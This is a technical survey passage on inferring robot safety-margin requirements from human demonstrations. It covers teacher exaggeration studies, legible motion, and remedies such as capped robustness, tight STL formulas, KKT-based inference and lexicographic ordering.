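There is good evidence that people exaggerate when they teach. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people who did a task with people who showed someone else how to do it. In the first of two online experiments, sixty participants moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Those in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while those in the "show" group earned one if a partner who saw their moves but didn't know the goal then did well.

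Entering a goal already reveals which one it is, yet the show group also chose more revealing routes. For two of the goals, Ho and colleagues counted the paths approaching from the side that best ruled out the alternatives. On a scale from 0 to 3, the show group averaged 1.82 and the do group 1.05. For the third goal, where their model predicted no difference, the show group swerved more often, perhaps to make the final move toward the goal more obvious.

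The second experiment, also with sixty participants, is more relevant to the problem of margins. The grid contained white tiles, which were always safe, and tiles in three other colors. Each of these colors could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, and the experimenters told everyone which were safe. The show group also knew that another person would watch their moves, learn from them, and use that knowledge on a different grid.

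| Average behavior | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| variety of colored tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| share of visits to colored tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The show group exaggerated their routes by taking detours over safe colored tiles and moving back and forth between them. The two groups won about the same number of points, because stepping on safe tiles carried no penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much people would have exaggerated if every extra step had carried a large penalty.

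Ho and colleagues explain this behavior with a model in which the teacher anticipates what an observer will infer. If $R$ is the reward to teach and ξ a trajectory, the teacher chooses ξ with probability

$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid \xi)^{\alpha},$$

where $P_{\text{observe}}$ is the belief of an observer who assumes that the teacher is simply doing the task. A larger α makes the teacher choose the most informative trajectories more consistently.

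The model shows how a driver who prefers B's path could end up demonstrating C's. Suppose a learner knows of two kinds of driver, hurried and careful, and considers them equally likely. The first two rows below are made-up probabilities of choosing each path in ordinary driving. The other two follow from the model with α = 1:

| | A's path | B's path | C's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| hurried driver | 70% | 25% | 5% |
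| careful driver | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| observer's belief that the driver is careful | 22% | 67% | 86% |
| careful driver who is teaching | 13% | 38% | 49% |

The careful driver usually takes B's path, but when teaching with α = 5 shows C's path 78% of the time, because a hurried driver would hardly ever take it. A learner that considers only these two kinds of driver correctly concludes from this exaggeration that the driver is careful, and would then usually take B's path itself. But a learner that treats the 3 m margin as the target keeps twice the distance the driver prefers. An exaggerated demonstration can therefore be good evidence of which requirement matters even when it is a poor guide to how much margin the person wants.

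This distinction also affects the interpretation of another of Ho and colleagues' results. They gave the recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't account for teaching, and it recovered the true rewards better from the show group. However, they didn't let the algorithm assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. The true reward of a safe tile was zero, so repeated visits to one could raise its estimated reward to the correct value but no higher. Without this limit, the algorithm might have assigned a positive reward to orange tiles.

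In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the person is both performing an action and conveying something about it. That understanding gives pauses, repetitions and exaggerations their special meaning. A robustness score doesn't account for it, because the same formula applies whether or not the person was teaching.

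### How much exaggeration helps

Research on legible motion studies the reverse case, in which a robot exaggerates its movements and people interpret them. A motion is legible if an observer can quickly tell where it is going, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the two can conflict. The most direct path to one of two neighboring objects is predictable, but a path that bends away from the other object reveals the goal sooner. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) report that people worked with a robot more fluently when its motion was legible than when it was merely predictable.

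Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested how far a robot should bend its path to make its goal clear. They model an observer who assigns a path of cost $C$ a probability proportional to $e^{-C}$, the same exponential form that turns robustness into a probability. A path's legibility is the probability this observer assigns to the correct goal, averaged over the path with more weight on the early part. A program then bends the path to increase this score.

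They found that when there are two goals, bending the path further always raises the score, even when the path has become absurd. The optimization has no natural stopping point, so they limited the path's cost and tested limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 alongside the direct path. Each participant watched a slow video of one path and stopped it when they felt confident of the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored more the sooner they came. The experiment produced 297 usable responses.

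Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct one. The score peaked at 40, and further exaggeration didn't significantly reduce it. In a follow-up study, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. At a limit of 320, they were less confident about the goal than at 40 and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither goal. The paper gives p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence, but this looks like a misprint because the $t$ value of 2.43 implies a much smaller p. The result for "neither goal" is clearer ($t = 5.7$, p < 0.001).

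In the exponential model, more exaggeration always counts as stronger evidence, but real observers eventually stop believing the explanation. An uncapped robustness score has the same fault because every extra meter of clearance counts equally.

Exaggeration can also reduce a safety margin. When Dragan and Srinivasa placed an obstacle in the scene, the legible path moved closer to it than people would expect because the path had to point away from the wrong goal. A's margin could therefore also be narrow because A was teaching, and was trying to make the goal obvious rather than the obstacle.

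None of these experiments used STL scores. Ho and colleagues studied people on grids of discrete tiles, which had no clearance to measure, and Dragan and Srinivasa studied how people read robots rather than how robots read people. The experiments support the claim that teachers exaggerate, but they don't show by how many meters a person would exceed a clearance limit. An experimenter could measure this by asking each person to drive around the same obstacle twice, once for themselves and once to teach a robot, and comparing the margins.

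### The case for large margins

Favoring large margins can make sense even when the demonstrator's intent is unknown. The robot won't reproduce a path perfectly, and robustness measures how large a disturbance a path can absorb. If the robot's closest approach varies with a standard deviation of 20 cm, copying A's path would break the limit 16% of the time, and copying B's would break it about once in 3.5 million runs. Ranking B above A therefore makes the robot safer, even if B kept the extra distance by accident.

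By the same calculation, preferring C to B adds almost no safety. B's margin already absorbs nearly every error this robot makes, so two more meters do little except slow it down. Disturbances justify a margin large enough for the robot in use, and that size depends on the robot's precision rather than the demonstrator's.

Defenders of margins can also point out that more clearance usually comes at the expense of something else. C kept 2.8 m more distance than A but drove for 6.5 s longer, about 2.3 s per meter. If the formula includes the deadline, the combined score falls once the detour takes too much time. When the combined score is the minimum of the clearance and deadline margins, more clearance raises it only while the clearance margin is the smaller one.

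How well this works depends on the deadline and the scales. The table assumes that every extra meter costs 2.3 s and that the obstacle stands in the hall where the closest approach can be at most 5 m, which leaves room for a margin of at most 4 m:

| Requirement on time | Scale | Clearance margin with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | meters and seconds | 2.5 m |
| 20 s | shares of 10 m and 40 s | 1.3 m |
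| 20 s | meters and milliseconds | 3.6 m |
| 40 s | meters and seconds | 4 m |
| none | meters | 4 m |

In the first two rows, the deadline limits the detour, though at different distances. In the third row, a millisecond counts as much as a meter, so the robot swings out until it barely arrives on time. With a loose deadline or none, it keeps as far away as the walls allow. It would do the same if the detour drained the battery or annoyed people and no requirement covered those effects.

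A weighted sum is even less reliable. If clearance and time are weighted equally and their scales are 10 m and 40 s, an extra meter raises the clearance score by 0.1 and lowers the time score by only about 0.06. The robot therefore always scores higher by moving farther away. The earlier example with safety and time margins showed the same tendency of a weighted sum to favor extremes.

### When a robot trains on the score

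An exaggerated margin can do more harm in training than in ranking. A ranking only orders recorded behaviors, so at worst it puts C first. A robot that trains on the score can go beyond C, as far as the wall of the hall if nothing stops it. Methods that replace the demonstrations with the robot's own best runs then infer the next reward from margins that no person demonstrated. The penalty on differences between margins, described earlier, slows this down only if another requirement is met less well.

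Bozkurt and colleagues' objection to maximizing expected robustness, described earlier, is based on what that objective rewards, not on a failure they observed. They report that, in their simulations, their method led to both higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness than robustness-based rewards did. That doesn't show that the robots trained on those rewards exaggerated. They may have done worse because a score that depends on the whole history of a run is hard to learn from, which was the main problem Bozkurt and colleagues set out to solve.

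Some published results show what can happen when a score omits part of what people want. In the intersection test by Halder and colleagues, the car left the road under a version of time robustness, which ignores distance. The test did not involve an exaggerated demonstration.

A test with a simulated four-legged robot is a less dramatic example. Atasever and colleagues compared rewards based on STL formulas with a reward program written by a language model (Text2Reward) and a hand-engineered reward. They measured energy use per unit of weight and distance:

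| Commanded speed | STL rewards (two versions) | Text2Reward | Hand-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 2.63 and 2.63 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.37 and 1.26 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| 2.1 m/s | 1.02 and 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.40 |

At 0.3 m/s, all four robots followed the commanded speed in every run, but those with STL rewards used more than twice as much energy as the others. The predicates available for the formulas describe foot contact, body stability and leg rhythm, but not energy. This omission is a plausible explanation for the higher energy use, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. At the highest speed, the STL rewards compared well, and the hand-engineered reward never produced the commanded speed.

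### Capping the margin

Two test cases help compare several remedies that limit the influence of large margins. In the first, C is exaggerating and would keep only 2 m in ordinary driving. In the second, A drives past at a steady 1.2 m, but sensor noise lowers the smallest of 100 readings to about 0.95 m, which looks like a violation.

The simplest remedy is to cap the margin with a function such as $\tanh(\rho/0.5)$, where the margin ρ is in meters. It turns margins of 0.2, 1 and 3 m into 0.38, 0.96 and 1.00, so B and C become nearly equal. The table shows the exponential weights with β = 1. The noisy rows assume that all three drivers hold a steady distance and lose 0.25 m to noise:

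| Margins | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncapped | 5% | 11% | 84% |
| capped | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| uncapped, noisy | 5% | 11% | 84% |
| capped, noisy | 15% | 41% | 45% |

Capping cuts the exaggerated demonstration's share from 84% to 40%, but it doesn't help with the noisy demonstration and even makes the weights more sensitive to noise. Without a cap, subtracting the same 0.25 m from every margin leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The capped score is steep near zero and flat farther out, so the same noise lowers A's score a great deal and C's not at all.

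A cap also balances clearance against time in the weighted sum. With clearance capped, time divided by 40 s and equal weights, the sum is highest at a clearance margin of about 1.2 m instead of at the wall. That is close to the extra meter that C would keep in ordinary driving, but only because 0.5 m happened to be a good choice of scale.

Atasever and colleagues divide the robustness of each formula by a typical value from successful runs before applying tanh, so that formulas with naturally large margins don't dominate the reward. If those runs have exaggerated margins, however, the reward levels off at a larger margin. With C's 3 m as the typical value, a margin of 1 m would score only 0.32 and a margin of 3 m would score 0.76, so the robot would still gain a lot by copying the exaggeration. In manipulation tasks, they add a reward for completing each stage in order, which the robot can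 collect only once. This limits a different problem, where the robot repeats an easy stage for more reward.

A cap removes real preferences along with exaggerated ones. If C does want 4 m of clearance, a learner with this cap can hardly distinguish C from B.

### Tight formulas

When the thresholds are unknown, a learner can treat a large margin as a sign that the formula is too loose, rather than that the demonstration is good. In *TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and Seshia, 2019), the user supplies recordings of acceptable behavior and an STL formula with blanks for thresholds and time limits. *TeLEx* then fills in the blanks to make the formula tight, meaning that the recordings all satisfy it, but only just.

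Tightness matters because examples of acceptable behavior alone can't rule out a formula that is too loose. A, B and C all stay at least 1 cm from the obstacle, but that is useless as a description of how they drive. If a learner has no way to query the limit and no examples that violate it, it needs some reason to prefer a limit of 1.2 m to one of 1 cm.

The effect of C's exaggeration depends on who else takes part. From C's recording alone, the tightest formula requires 4 m, so the exaggeration becomes a rule. With A and B included, the limit is 1.2 m and C's extra distance has no effect. One person who doesn't exaggerate is therefore enough to keep the learner from adopting the exaggeration, but if all three are teaching and each adds a meter, the limit rises to 2.2 m.

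Noise has the opposite effect. A's noisy recording lowers the limit to 0.95 m, and one faulty reading of 0.8 m would lower it to 0.8 m. Atasever and colleagues fit thresholds to quantiles instead of the most extreme reading. If 5% of A's readings are allowed to fall below the limit, it becomes about 1.04 m, close to the true requirement in this example.

The choice of quantile can't guarantee a safe threshold. For a task where a robot stands a peg upright and lets go, Atasever and colleagues' program set a tolerance of 15.9° from vertical, but the peg tips over at 11.8°. The robot got the peg upright at some point in 59% of the tests, but the peg was still upright at the end in only 5%. With the other two kinds of reward, it was upright at the end in about 50%, although those robots could succeed while still holding the peg.

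Another way to handle errors is to let the formula fit most of the examples instead of all of them. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) summarizes one such method for examples whose good or bad labels are unreliable. With only three demonstrations, it is hard to know which one to ignore. A learner that leaves out C as exaggerated gets a clearance limit of 1.2 m and a deadline of 14 s, while one that leaves out A as careless gets 2 m and 18.5 s.

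### Explaining the detour

Tightness doesn't measure whether the demonstrator gave anything up to keep a margin. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, by Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson, addresses that question by assuming that demonstrators are reasonably efficient. The learner can then look for requirements, and if necessary a cost function such as travel time, that would make the demonstrated path close to the best one available.

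The method relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of many constrained problems. Under one condition, stationarity, if a small change to the path would lower the cost, a constraint must be preventing that change. Under another, complementary slackness, a constraint can do this only where the path touches its boundary. A requirement met with margin to spare therefore can't explain a detour. C's path is 3 m from the boundary of the 1 m limit, so the true limit is stricter, C's cost includes something besides time, or the path is inefficient.

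Because real demonstrations are rarely optimal, Chou and colleagues turn these two conditions into penalties. Applied to a single closest approach $d$ with a limit $c$, and with time as the cost at 2.3 s per meter, the penalty is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; |2.3 - \lambda| + \lambda\,(d - c),$$

where λ is the strength of the push from the constraint. If C is the only demonstrator, a limit of 4 m gives a penalty of zero, so the learner mistakes the exaggeration for a rule, as a tight formula does. With all three people, the limit can't exceed A's 1.2 m. The penalties at that limit are 0 for A, 1.84 for B and 2.3 for C. They would be the same if C had gone even farther out, because the penalty stops growing once the margin exceeds 1 m. The learner writes off the rest of C's detour as inefficiency.

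This approach has an advantage when the demonstrator did not need a detour to get the margin. If the shortest route already passes 4 m from the obstacle, no constraint needs to alter it, and every limit up to 4 m explains the path equally well. A tight formula would set the limit at 4 m, even though the path gives no evidence for that value over a smaller one. Chou and colleagues likewise doubt that tightness is the most informative measure when demonstrators are pursuing a goal.

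The method is less suited to noisy demonstrations. It relaxes the efficiency conditions but still requires every demonstration to satisfy the formula, so A's noisy recording again lowers the limit to 0.95 m. The learner also needs a model of the robot's motion and either the demonstrator's cost or a formula for it with unknown parameters. Demonstrators who are teaching also violate the method's main assumption. Ho and colleagues' participants took detours that made sense only as communication, and a learner that tries to explain such a detour by a cost or constraint may well infer a wrong one.

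*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combines a known task reward with a search for the missing requirements. One program proposes temporal logic formulas that all the demonstrations satisfy and the robot's earlier runs violate. A second program then trains the robot to collect as much reward as possible without violating the latest formula, and the two alternate. A formula's score depends on the sign of the robustness but not its size, so a large margin does not give a demonstration or a robot run more weight.

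The method ignores the size of the margin, but it can still learn an exaggerated limit. If C is the only demonstrator and the first formula requires 2 m, the robot passes at 2 m and arrives sooner than C. The next formula has to exclude that run too, so the limit tends to move toward 4 m. Noise is a more serious problem, because a single demonstration that violates a formula reduces that formula's score to zero. In four simulated tasks, Cho and colleagues found fewer violations than with earlier methods and rewards comparable to the experts', but the method needs demonstrations that reliably satisfy the true requirement.

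### Putting the requirements in order

A lexicographic ordering compares two behaviors on the most important requirement first and moves on to the next only if they tie, so success on a lower requirement can't make up for a failure on a higher one. Puranic and colleagues intend a similar order between hard and soft requirements, but their weighted sum of margins doesn't enforce it.

The ranking depends on what the learner compares at each step. If it compared raw clearance margins, C would rank above B and A, and one extra centimeter of clearance would outweigh any amount of time. Halder and colleagues compare violations instead, so all margins above zero count as equal. A, B and C then tie on clearance and on the deadline. If the next criterion is the shortest time, the order is A, B, C, with the exaggerated demonstration last.

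Exact lexicographic planning is slow because the usual method solves a separate optimization problem for each requirement, one after another. Halder and colleagues instead sort the violations into a limited number of levels and combine them into a single number. If two requirements each have levels from 0 to 3, for example, the combined number is four times the clearance level plus the time level, so one level of clearance violation outweighs even the worst delay. They prefer such an ordering to weights, which tend to depend on the situation, are easy to misinterpret and often require rescaled margins.

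Under a strict ordering, the noisy demonstration, A, ranks behind B and C because of an apparent 5 cm violation, however much faster A was. A designer can reduce this problem by setting the levels so that violations of up to 10 cm count as zero. With 100 noisy readings, the chance that A seems to violate the requirement then drops from 90% to about 13%. However, a driver who really came 10 cm too close would also pass, and could rank above B for arriving sooner.

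The user has to supply the order of the requirements, so the demonstrations contribute little to it. Even if C wants to keep 4 m away, the learner will rank that drive last unless someone adds a requirement for that distance.
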